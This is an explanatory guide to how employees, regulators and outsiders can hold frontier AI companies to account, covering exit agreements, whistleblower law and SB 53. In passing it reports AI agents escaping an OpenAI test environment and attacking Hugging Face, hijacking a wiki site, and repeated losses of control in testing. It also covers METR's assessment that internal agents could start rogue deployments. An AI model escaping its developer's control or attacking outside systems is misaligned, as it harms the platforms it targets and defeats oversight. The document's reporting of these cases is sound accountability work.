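# Holding frontier AI companies to account: employee agreements, whistleblowing, disclosure and training data

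## What employees and outsiders can see inside an AI company

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Usually only the company can fully explain how a model behaved in testing, what has gone wrong with it since, and which books and websites it learned from. The company also decides most of what it publishes. Holding it to account means obtaining that information and acting on it, whether through a regulator, a court, the press or the company's own board.

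In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The second complaint is now partly out of date, although companies still keep a good deal of information private. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them) and a report on each new model, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

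### Who knows what

Staff see the most inside an AI company. Safety testers read the raw results before anyone decides which to publish, engineers who handle an incident read the logs, and the data team knows where the training material came from. Contractors see some of this too. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

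But staff can see only what the company's monitoring catches. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own account is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. So even an employee with full access to OpenAI's internal messages that week might have found nothing to report.

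Regulators see what companies must file and what regulators can legally demand. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes these summaries as confidential, and the law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. State officials may therefore know about an incident that a journalist cannot learn about through a records request.

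Legal demands can, in principle, obtain more information. At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a compulsory demand for evidence. The California Department of Justice described it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) as part of its inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. According to the department, OpenAI produced mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state's lawyers also say that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, and no court has decided the case. If the figure is right, the state obtained an important number but very little of the detail behind it.

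Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims, and they need the company's permission to do so. The fullest example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the unedited reasoning that the models write out as they work. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not one that would be hard to stop. Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion with much confidence from published documents alone.

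The terms of access were generous to the companies, however. Each could leave the exercise silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR noted a redaction only where it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back. To its credit, METR published all of this, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. OpenAI set narrower terms after the Hugging Face attack, asking METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

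The public sees only published documents, leaks, and whatever comes out in court. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI developers on 100 disclosure items, one point each. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may be because the team rewrote the items in between, but the average is low either way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were all in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

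Companies also control when they disclose incidents. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and that the public learned of it from independent researchers. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents.

### Terms that recur

Two kinds of contract term limit what staff may say. Confidentiality clauses forbid revealing non-public company information, while non-disparagement clauses forbid criticising the company, even with true and public information. Suppose a former employee reads a system card, the report that a company publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and known risks, and writes online that the tests were weak. Because every fact in the post is public, it does not breach a confidentiality clause, but it may well breach a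 non-disparagement clause. If the same person instead praised the company by quoting an unpublished test score, that would breach the confidentiality clause but not the non-disparagement clause.

Either clause is harder to defy when money depends on it. Vested equity means shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for an agreed time. Someone with a grant of 4,000 units that vest evenly over four years owns 3,000 after three years and would ordinarily expect to keep them after leaving. A company that can cancel those units, or stop their owner from selling them, has leverage over former employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms.

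A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Lawyers call such punishment retaliation, whether it is dismissal or something milder. The law protects only certain people who report certain subjects to certain recipients, so an employee may be protected when reporting facts to one recipient but not when reporting the same facts to another. The protection does not require the recipient to act on the report.

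Training data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Wan and colleagues sort its sources into public data, data from the company's own users, licensed data, material that people produce for training, and synthetic data, which other models generate. A company may disclose one source but not another. Lawsuits over training data have mostly concerned material that companies copied without a licence.

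Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. An investigative subpoena lets an official demand similar evidence before suing anyone. Neither process by itself makes the evidence public. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery, so opposing lawyers may read files that the public never sees.

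### The main routes

| Route | Who can use it | What it can reveal | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern internally | Staff, and contractors if the company lets them | Test results, incidents and data sources, to managers or the board | Managers who ignore or punish the report |
| Protected disclosure to an official | Employees; contractors under some laws | Breaches of law and, under some laws, serious dangers | The employer, by retaliating; the agency, by doing nothing |
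| Speaking to the press, researchers or the public | Anyone with inside knowledge | Whatever the speaker knows | The company, through contract terms, dismissal or a lawsuit |
| Reading what the company publishes | Anyone | Safety policies, selected test results, a summary of training data | The company, by redacting or omitting |
| Outside evaluation | Organisations that the company invites | Unreleased models and internal practice | The company, which sets the terms |
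| Official investigation | Attorneys general and federal agencies | Internal documents and incident records | The company, by objecting or delaying until a court rules |
| Lawsuit with discovery | People or states with a legal claim | Internal documents and sworn testimony | A judge, by dismissing the case or sealing documents; the parties, by settling |
| Testing a released model | Anyone with access to it | How it behaves, and whether it reproduces a given text | The company, by limiting access or changing the model |

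The company appears in the last column of nearly every row, but its power to block varies a lot. It can turn down an evaluator. In a lawsuit, it cannot refuse discovery, but it can end the case by paying to settle, as Anthropic did for $1.5 billion in a suit over books.

Testimony to legislators is partly a disclosure to officials and partly a public statement. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told US senators that he had resigned because he lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own. He asked for an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency. A hearing gives an insider a large audience, but it happens only if a legislator wants to hold one.

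### The argument over secrecy

AI companies have real reasons to keep some things secret. A description of a company's computer systems and access permissions would help anyone trying to break in. Training methods are expensive to develop, and a competitor who reads about them can avoid that expense. Incident logs and training sets can contain private conversations and personal details that people never agreed to make public. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. For example, a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would serve as instructions. California's legislators accepted much of this reasoning in SB 53, which, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

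Hilton and colleagues, the insiders behind the open letter, also accepted that some confidentiality is justified. They asked staff to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also said that once an adequate anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body exists, staff should raise concerns there first. Until companies build such a channel, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. They also wanted an end to agreements that forbid criticism over risks. None of the reasons above for confidentiality supports a non-disparagement clause, since a critic who relies on public facts reveals no secrets.

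Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this leaves out many of the most serious AI risks, because legislators have not yet made the conduct illegal. They write that it is unclear whether US law would have protected an OpenAI employee who, before the Hugging Face attack, saw that the test environment might not be secure and warned a government body. Federal law generally protects private-sector workers who report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception. Sayidali and colleagues favour a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would also protect AI workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health and safety. Congress had not passed it when they wrote in August 2026.

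Later events strengthen the example. California now argues that OpenAI's conduct did break the law, under statutes on unfair business practices and public nuisance that long predate AI agents. If the state wins, the hypothetical employee was reporting a violation. But an engineer could hardly have been expected to work that out in June, and a legal protection does little for employees who must guess what an attorney general will plead in November to know whether it covers them.

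The companies' reasons for secrecy are strong against publication but much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator, which does not compete with the company and can keep a dangerous test result private. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, makes a similar distinction. He says California law generally protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, and he doubts that it should cover disclosures to private outside groups. The weakness of his position is that the public must trust the regulator as well as the company, because nobody outside can tell if officials fail to act on a confidential warning.

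Some evidence also suggests that companies withhold more than they need to. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index and, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), was the only company to give outside researchers enough detail to replicate its training data. IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, and it sells mainly to businesses, which may insist on knowing what they are buying. Its example is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI or Anthropic could safely reveal about dangerous capabilities, but stronger evidence that they could disclose more about their training data.

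### Timeline, May 2024 to November 2026

- 18 May 2024: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he is "embarrassed" by exit terms that threatened vested equity and promises to change them, as TechRepublic reported.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the "right to warn" letter.
- September 2025: Anthropic agrees to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit over books.
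- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53, with effect from January 2026.
- May 2026: METR publishes its report on internal AI agents at four companies.
- 26 August 2026: OpenAI publishes a 37-page account of the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page analysis.
- About 1 October 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers over alleged sharing of confidential information, in the same week that California serves its subpoena.
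- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI, as ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

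## Reading an AI company's employment and exit agreements

Someone who works for an AI company usually signs several agreements, any of which can restrict what they say. The first are an employment contract and a confidentiality agreement. Equity comes with its own papers, sometimes from a separate holding company. On leaving, the employee may also receive an exit agreement, which usually includes a release, a promise to give up legal claims against the company. It is worth collecting all of these before signing any, because one line in the equity papers can determine what the employee would lose by refusing the exit agreement years later.

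### Going through a clause

Take an invented example:

> You will not, during your employment or at any time afterwards, make any statement that disparages the Company, its products or its officers. You will not reveal that this clause exists. If you breach it, the Company may cancel your Units without payment.

Unless the contract defines "disparages" narrowly, the word may cover any remark that makes the company look bad. Even a true remark can breach the contract, because truth is a defence to a defamation claim but not to a claim for breach of contract. "Any statement" covers a private email to a journalist as well as a newspaper article.

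"At any time afterwards" means for life. Many contracts instead state no length for the ban, and a "survival" clause near the end lists the terms that still apply after the job ends. A reader who skips that list may think the ban stops on the last day of work.

The second sentence makes the ban itself secret, which also misleads outsiders. If no former employee will criticise the company, a journalist cannot tell whether they are content or forbidden to speak. An employee should check that a term like this at least lets them show the agreement to a lawyer.

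The employee has to look up "Units" in the equity papers to see what money depends on the clause. The company may be able to cancel the units, buy them back at a price it sets, or exclude their holder from share sales. The last two can cost the employee nearly as much as cancellation. A private company's shares have no public market, so staff can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, often called a tender offer. If the company excludes someone from every tender offer, they cannot turn their units into money, even if the units are valuable on paper.

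The example clause has no exceptions. A better one would explicitly allow reports to regulators, sworn testimony, conversations with a lawyer, and discussion of working conditions. Some contracts have only a general phrase such as "except as permitted by law", which is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know what the law permits.

Finally, the words "you will not" bind only the employee. Under a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. That sounds fairer, and it may matter a lot to someone who left after a quarrel and needs a good reputation to find work. But a company can hardly control what thousands of staff say, so it often promises only that a few named executives will not criticise the employee.

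Two other terms are worth checking even though they don't mention speech. The governing-law clause determines which country's or state's law decides whether the ban is valid, and an arbitration clause may send any dispute to a private hearing.

### How OpenAI tied silence to equity

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the central passage. The agreement barred former staff from ever criticising OpenAI, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

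OpenAI pays staff partly in equity units, and its equity documents required departing employees to sign a "general release" or lose their vested units. An ordinary release only gives up legal claims, but OpenAI's also banned criticism of the company. Employees apparently saw the full text only when they were leaving, so someone who had read every page carefully on joining could still have missed the ban.

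A leaked separation letter, quoted on Hasnain's blog, required departing employees with vested units to sign within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative replied that the signature was due within seven days.

One former employee refused to sign and found a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped warning that it might cancel his units and warned instead that he might be unable to sell them. The holding company's incorporation papers gave it wide discretion to cancel units or block their sale.

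Senior people signed these documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, signed the separation letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. Sam Altman signed the holding company's papers, which were dated April 2023.

That was awkward for Altman, who had responded to the first report by promising that vested equity was safe whether or not people signed. He also wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have, according to Gizmodo. The leaked papers don't disprove this. Chief executives sign long documents that lawyers prepare, and Altman signed the papers that created the power but not the letters that used it. Kwon's position is harder to defend. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it only about a month earlier, yet he had signed a letter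 that stated the threat plainly.

On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also said it would not enforce non-disparagement terms, or non-solicitation terms, which stop leavers from recruiting former colleagues. In a public statement, OpenAI said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that Kwon apologised for the distress, and described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

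The exception has a reasonable basis, because a mutual clause is a bargain and a company that frees the other side may want to know whether its own promise still stands. But the people most likely to negotiate a mutual clause are departing senior employees with lawyers, who often know the most. OpenAI did not publish how many people the exception covered or who they were. It could have offered each of them a mutual release, which would have let both sides speak.

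The memo also did not promise that owners could sell their units, only that OpenAI would not cancel them. The former employee with the lawyer had already been threatened with being unable to sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had changed its policy so that current and former staff could sell on the same terms. That change mattered about as much as the memo, though it drew much less attention.

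### What refusing could have cost Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024. He put nearly $2 million at risk, rounded here to $2 million. The expected loss from refusing is that sum multiplied by the chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, which the person refusing has to guess. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the refuser expects | Expected loss |
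|---|---|
| A 10% chance that OpenAI cancels the units | $200,000 |
| A 50% chance that OpenAI cancels the units | $1,000,000 |
| A 10% chance of cancellation, and a 40% chance of exclusion from sales, which halves the units' value | $200,000 + $400,000 = $600,000 |

In the last row, exclusion from sales accounts for twice as much of the loss as cancellation does, so a company could promise never to cancel anything and still keep most of its leverage.

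Expected loss also understates how frightening the choice is for someone with few other savings. Kokotajlo wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If $2 million is 85%, the family had about $2.35 million in all and would have had about $350,000 left after a cancellation. Economists often model such fear with logarithmic utility, which means that each halving of wealth hurts equally, however rich the person is. On that model, a 10% risk of losing 85% of everything is as bad as losing about 17% for certain:

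1 − 0.15^0.1 ≈ 0.17

That is roughly $400,000, twice the figure in the top row. The threat was strongest against staff who were not already rich, because a colleague with the same units and $20 million in other assets would worry little about the same risk.

Kokotajlo kept his right to criticise the company by refusing to sign the exit agreement, but he had no right to reveal company secrets because, as he pointed out, the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied. Earlier contracts stay in force for anyone who declines an exit agreement.

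On 23 May OpenAI promised that people who had not signed would keep their units too, so if the company keeps its word, Kokotajlo's refusal cost him nothing. OpenAI stressed that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that is weak evidence that the threat was harmless. If the threat led nearly everyone to sign, OpenAI would have had few units to cancel. Kokotajlo's case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have carried out the threat either, because he left in April and a 60-day deadline would not have expired before the memo went out.

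### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on LessWrong to users' claims that the company also had secret non-disparagement agreements. He wrote that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He denied that it had ever tied them to vested equity.

If that is right, the pressure was much milder than at OpenAI. Severance pay is extra money that a company offers when it ends someone's job, so employees who turn it down keep what they have already earned. OpenAI was threatening to take that away. But the result for the public is similar, because someone who needs the money signs and then says nothing.

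McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say that they had, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this point. Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since the start of June. It would not enforce them against people who had already signed and who raised safety concerns. A former employee who wanted to criticise the company's treatment of staff or its lobbying could not rely on this promise, and it is not always obvious whether a complaint is about safety.

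In October 2024 Anthropic added a fuller commitment to its safety framework, saying that any future non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. A published policy is better than a forum comment, since outsiders can hold the company to it and notice if the wording changes. But a company can still revise a policy without asking the people who relied on it.

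### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's dispute is more recent and concerns the employment contract itself. On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some London staff had contracts forbidding them to criticise Google even after they left. The newspaper had read one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish report, notes that the ban had no end date. Google has not disclosed how many people signed such contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

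Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned on 20 October over Google's military contracts. She then criticised the company in a BBC interview, although her contract forbade it. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, records that Liguori had always been ready to lose her job but thought that "being sued by Google is different". After she spoke, other British staff read their own contracts and found the same term. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that dozens joined an internal discussion about it and some referred to Orwell's *1984*.

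None of the reports mentions equity. The pressure comes from the possibility of a lawsuit and from when people signed. Many had to accept the clause to get the job, before they knew anything about the company that they might want to criticise. Someone leaving OpenAI in 2023 could at least weigh the money against what they had seen there.

Google says it does not enforce the restriction against former employees. Its contracts for new hires no longer include the part of the clause that continued after employment. A spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* repeats this statement from the Post.

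Staff have good reasons for wanting Google to amend the old contracts as well. One is that "We do not enforce this" describes past practice, which may change. Breese reports that an executive went further, telling UK staff that Google *will* not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving, but even that promise may not bind the company. In English law, a promise to give up a contractual right generally binds a company only if it receives something in return or makes the promise in a deed, a document with special formalities. Someone who relied on an informal promise can ask a court to hold the company to it, under a rule called promissory estoppel. But the promise must have been clear, and if the obligation is a continuing one, the company can often withdraw the promise by giving reasonable notice. An engineer planning to speak in 2029, when Google may have different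 executives, would be relying on what an executive said in 2026.

The other reason is that a clause can silence people without a lawsuit. Wilkins quotes an employee who argued that if Google cannot enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The clause does have that effect, though intimidation may not be the motive, since companies copy old templates for years without much thought. Google has decided that new staff don't need the restriction, so it has little reason to keep it for everyone else.

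This may have changed since. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company was looking to amend existing contracts retroactively. The article reports only an intention, with no date or statement from Google, so existing staff should assume for now that their contracts are unchanged. It also relays Liguori's finding that no other frontier lab has such a restrictive clause. That may be true today, but until May 2024 OpenAI's clause was just as restrictive and was backed by a financial threat.

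### Terms that the law will not enforce

Several laws cancel parts of a gagging clause even if the employee signed it, though each law covers less than people tend to hope.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. Its Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, and it expressly covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement's wording alone can break the rule. When the SEC brought its first case, against the engineering firm KBR in 2015, it knew of no employee whom the wording had stopped. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined a privately held energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

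The SEC awards whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, so a tip that leads to a $20 million penalty could earn $2 million to $6 million. A contract term that waives the award removes much of the incentive to report.

Anonymous whistleblowers used this rule against OpenAI in a July 2024 letter to the SEC's chair, which the Washington Post obtained. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made staff waive those awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. The letter asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce every agreement with a non-disclosure term and to fine it for each improper one. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected staff who made protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement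 terms from its exit process. Neither point fully answers the complaint. Someone who left in 2022 would not learn from a policy on the company's intranet that they may ignore the contract they signed.

But the SEC's job is to protect investors. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can rely on Rule 21F-17 only if the danger is also a securities matter, for example if the company told investors it had run tests that it hadn't. The rule also doesn't give anyone permission to talk to a newspaper.

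California goes further for people who work there. Since 2022, the state has not allowed exit agreements to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If an agreement has a non-disparagement clause, it must state that the employee may discuss conduct they have "reason to believe is unlawful". The employer must tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. A seven-day deadline like the one Vox found usually includes exactly five business days, so one public holiday would make it too short. SB 53, the state's AI law, separately bars AI companies from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to officials or to managers with power to act.

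The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers court filings made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and one that doesn't cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee. A missing notice can be a sign of careless drafting, but the immunity still applies. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, and because it concerns trade-secret law, a company may still try a claim for breach of contract.

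In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an employment contract, settlement or other agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. Under British law, such a disclosure can be about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law, which makes section 43J more useful for warnings about AI than most American rules. The next section covers which reports qualify and protection from dismissal.

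Section 43J would not protect every critic of Google, however. A protected disclosure has to convey information, and a disclosure to the press has to meet stricter conditions than one to a regulator. If a former DeepMind researcher told the BBC that working on military contracts is shameful, that would be an opinion about facts that are already public. It probably would not qualify, and the lifetime clause would still apply.

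All of these laws mostly protect people who take evidence to an official, whereas a non-disparagement clause mostly restricts people who give opinions to the public. The laws leave much of that restriction enforceable. Former staff who want to speak publicly therefore still depend on the company to release them from the clause, or on a judge who might find it unreasonable after an expensive case.

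OpenAI's old exit agreement had another possible weakness. A contract normally requires each side to give something. If staff already owned their vested units outright, OpenAI was offering them nothing new for their silence, and a court might have refused to enforce the agreement. OpenAI could have answered that the units had always been conditional, because the equity documents required departing staff to sign a release. No court decided the point, and most departing staff could not have risked $2 million to test it.

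### Notice periods and non-competes

Some terms that restrict where people work also affect speech indirectly. During a notice period, an employee is still employed by the company, even if it pays them to stay at home (known in British contracts as garden leave). They can still lose their job for criticising the company during this period, and Google's promise about leavers would not cover them.

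A non-compete temporarily bars a departing employee from joining a rival. Google DeepMind has used non-competes of up to a year in Britain, according to *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, urged staff to resist them. Google replied that its contracts were in line with industry norms and that the work was sensitive. The concern about sensitivity has some merit, because a researcher who joins a competitor knows their former employer's recent plans even if they take no files. But a year is a long time in AI research, and someone who faces a year out of the field will think harder before resigning over a safety dispute.

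Whether a non-compete is enforceable depends heavily on location. California voids almost all of them, including those signed in other states. English courts enforce them if they are no wider than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. An employee in London therefore has reason to check whether the contract defines "competitor" broadly enough to include a non-profit that tests AI models.

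### Telling a promise from a release

A company's announcement that it has dealt with an old clause may be a promise not to enforce it or a release that ends it. OpenAI used both kinds of language on the same day. According to CNBC, it told former staff in a memo that it would not enforce the terms, and said publicly that it was releasing people from them.

| | Promise not to enforce | Signed release |
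|---|---|---|
| Typical wording | "We do not enforce this" or "we will not enforce this" | "We release you from clause 9" or "clause 9 is deleted" |
| Typical form | A post, a press statement, a remark at a staff meeting | A document that identifies the person and the agreement, signed for the company |
| The clause afterwards | Remains in the contract | Ends |
| If the company changes its mind | It may be able to withdraw the promise, at least for future statements | It needs the employee to sign a new agreement |

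A written release is valid in California even if the employee gives nothing in return, but in England it is safest to ask for a deed.

Before signing an agreement, or before relying on a company's word about an old one:

- Collect the employment contract, the confidentiality agreement, the equity papers, the exit agreement and any later letters. Keep copies of your own agreements somewhere that does not depend on a work account.
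- Find every term that restricts speech, then look for a survival clause that extends it past the last day of work.
- Look for any duty to sign a document later, such as a general release, and ask to see that document now.
- Check separately whether the company can cancel vested equity, buy it back at its own price, or exclude its owner from sales.
- Note the deadline and ask in writing for more time if it is too short to find a lawyer.
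- If the company has announced a change, compare its exact words with the table above, and save a dated copy.
- Check who made the statement. A release should come from every company that holds rights under the agreements, including any holding company that issued the equity.
- Look for people and subjects that the announcement leaves out: mutual clauses, current staff, older contracts, or criticism that is not about safety.
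- If all you have is a promise, ask for a signed release that names the clause. A company that really has no intention of enforcing the clause gives up very little by signing.
- Remember that a release from a non-disparagement clause leaves the confidentiality clause in force.

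## Working out whether the law protects a disclosure

Even if a court refuses to enforce a gagging clause, the company can still dismiss the person who spoke unless an anti-retaliation law forbids it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* lists federal anti-retaliation laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but Congress has passed none for AI, so staff depend on state law and on federal laws about other subjects.

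It is safest to answer these questions before sending anything, because one wrong answer can remove the protection:

1. Who is speaking? Many laws protect only employees, which leaves out freelance testers and academics who test models unpaid. One Californian rule protects only staff with certain safety duties.
2. What is the report about? A serious danger may not count if nobody has broken a law.
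3. Who will receive it? An email to the attorney general may have protection that the same email to a newspaper lacks.
4. What does the speaker believe, and on what grounds? The speaker can usually be wrong, but needs to have had good reasons at the time. It helps to note what you had seen, and when, before you reported it.
5. Where does the speaker work, and for which company? An engineer in London and a colleague in San Francisco may send the same report and have different rights.

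AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, advises people with a high-stakes concern to see an independent lawyer before escalating it, even inside the company.

### California's general law

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, so section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code matters more to their staff than any other whistleblower law. It bars an employer from punishing an employee for reporting a breach of state or federal law, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe there was one (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). The law covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

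Section 1102.5 protects employees even when reporting problems is part of their job, which matters to safety researchers because companies pay them to find problems. It also bars an employer from punishing someone it wrongly suspects of having made a report, or an employee whose relative made one. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, since couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 protects family members when the report is about unlawful conduct.

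But section 1102.5 does not cover a danger that breaks no law, however serious. The law broken must also be American. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tells the European Commission that her employer has breached the EU's AI Act. She has not reported a violation of a state or federal statute, so the section probably would not protect her unless the same conduct was also unlawful in the United States.

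LawAI also says the section doesn't cover contractors. This is true of self-employed testers, but the definition of "employer" includes businesses that obtain workers from a labour agency, so a tester employed by an agency and placed at OpenAI may have a claim against OpenAI.

Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secret information, and an AI company can call much of its work a trade secret. The federal immunity for confidential reports of suspected violations helps, but it is sensible to leave out code, model designs and training methods unless the report can't be understood without them.

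An employer that retaliates owes the employee a penalty of up to $10,000, in addition to other remedies and possibly legal fees. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in that much about every ten minutes. The prospect of a lawsuit for lost earnings deters retaliation much more than the penalty does.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 created section 1107.1 of the Labor Code (full text on FindLaw), which protects some warnings about dangers that break no law. The section applies to companies that have trained a model, or started to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly exceeded that threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Companies often keep private how much computing they used, so their staff may be better able than outsiders to tell whether the law applies.

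The law protects only a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines these incidents to include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, and harm resulting from the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. LawAI thinks a court could read "covered employee" to include everyone in information security, or only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. A product engineer who happens to see an alarming test result can't count on being covered.

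The danger also has to be very large. It must result from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. And the harm must come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
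- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The threshold depends on how bad a single incident could be so, oddly, a near-certain accident that would injure 40 people does not qualify, but a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 1,000 people (10 expected deaths) may qualify if a court thinks that chance is "material". The definition's list of routes to harm also has gaps. LawAI notes that it excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, whatever their scale. LawAI's article on designing such laws gives another example, a model that is extremely good at helping terrorists use conventional explosives. The article discusses an earlier draft of SB 53, but the final text has the same gap.

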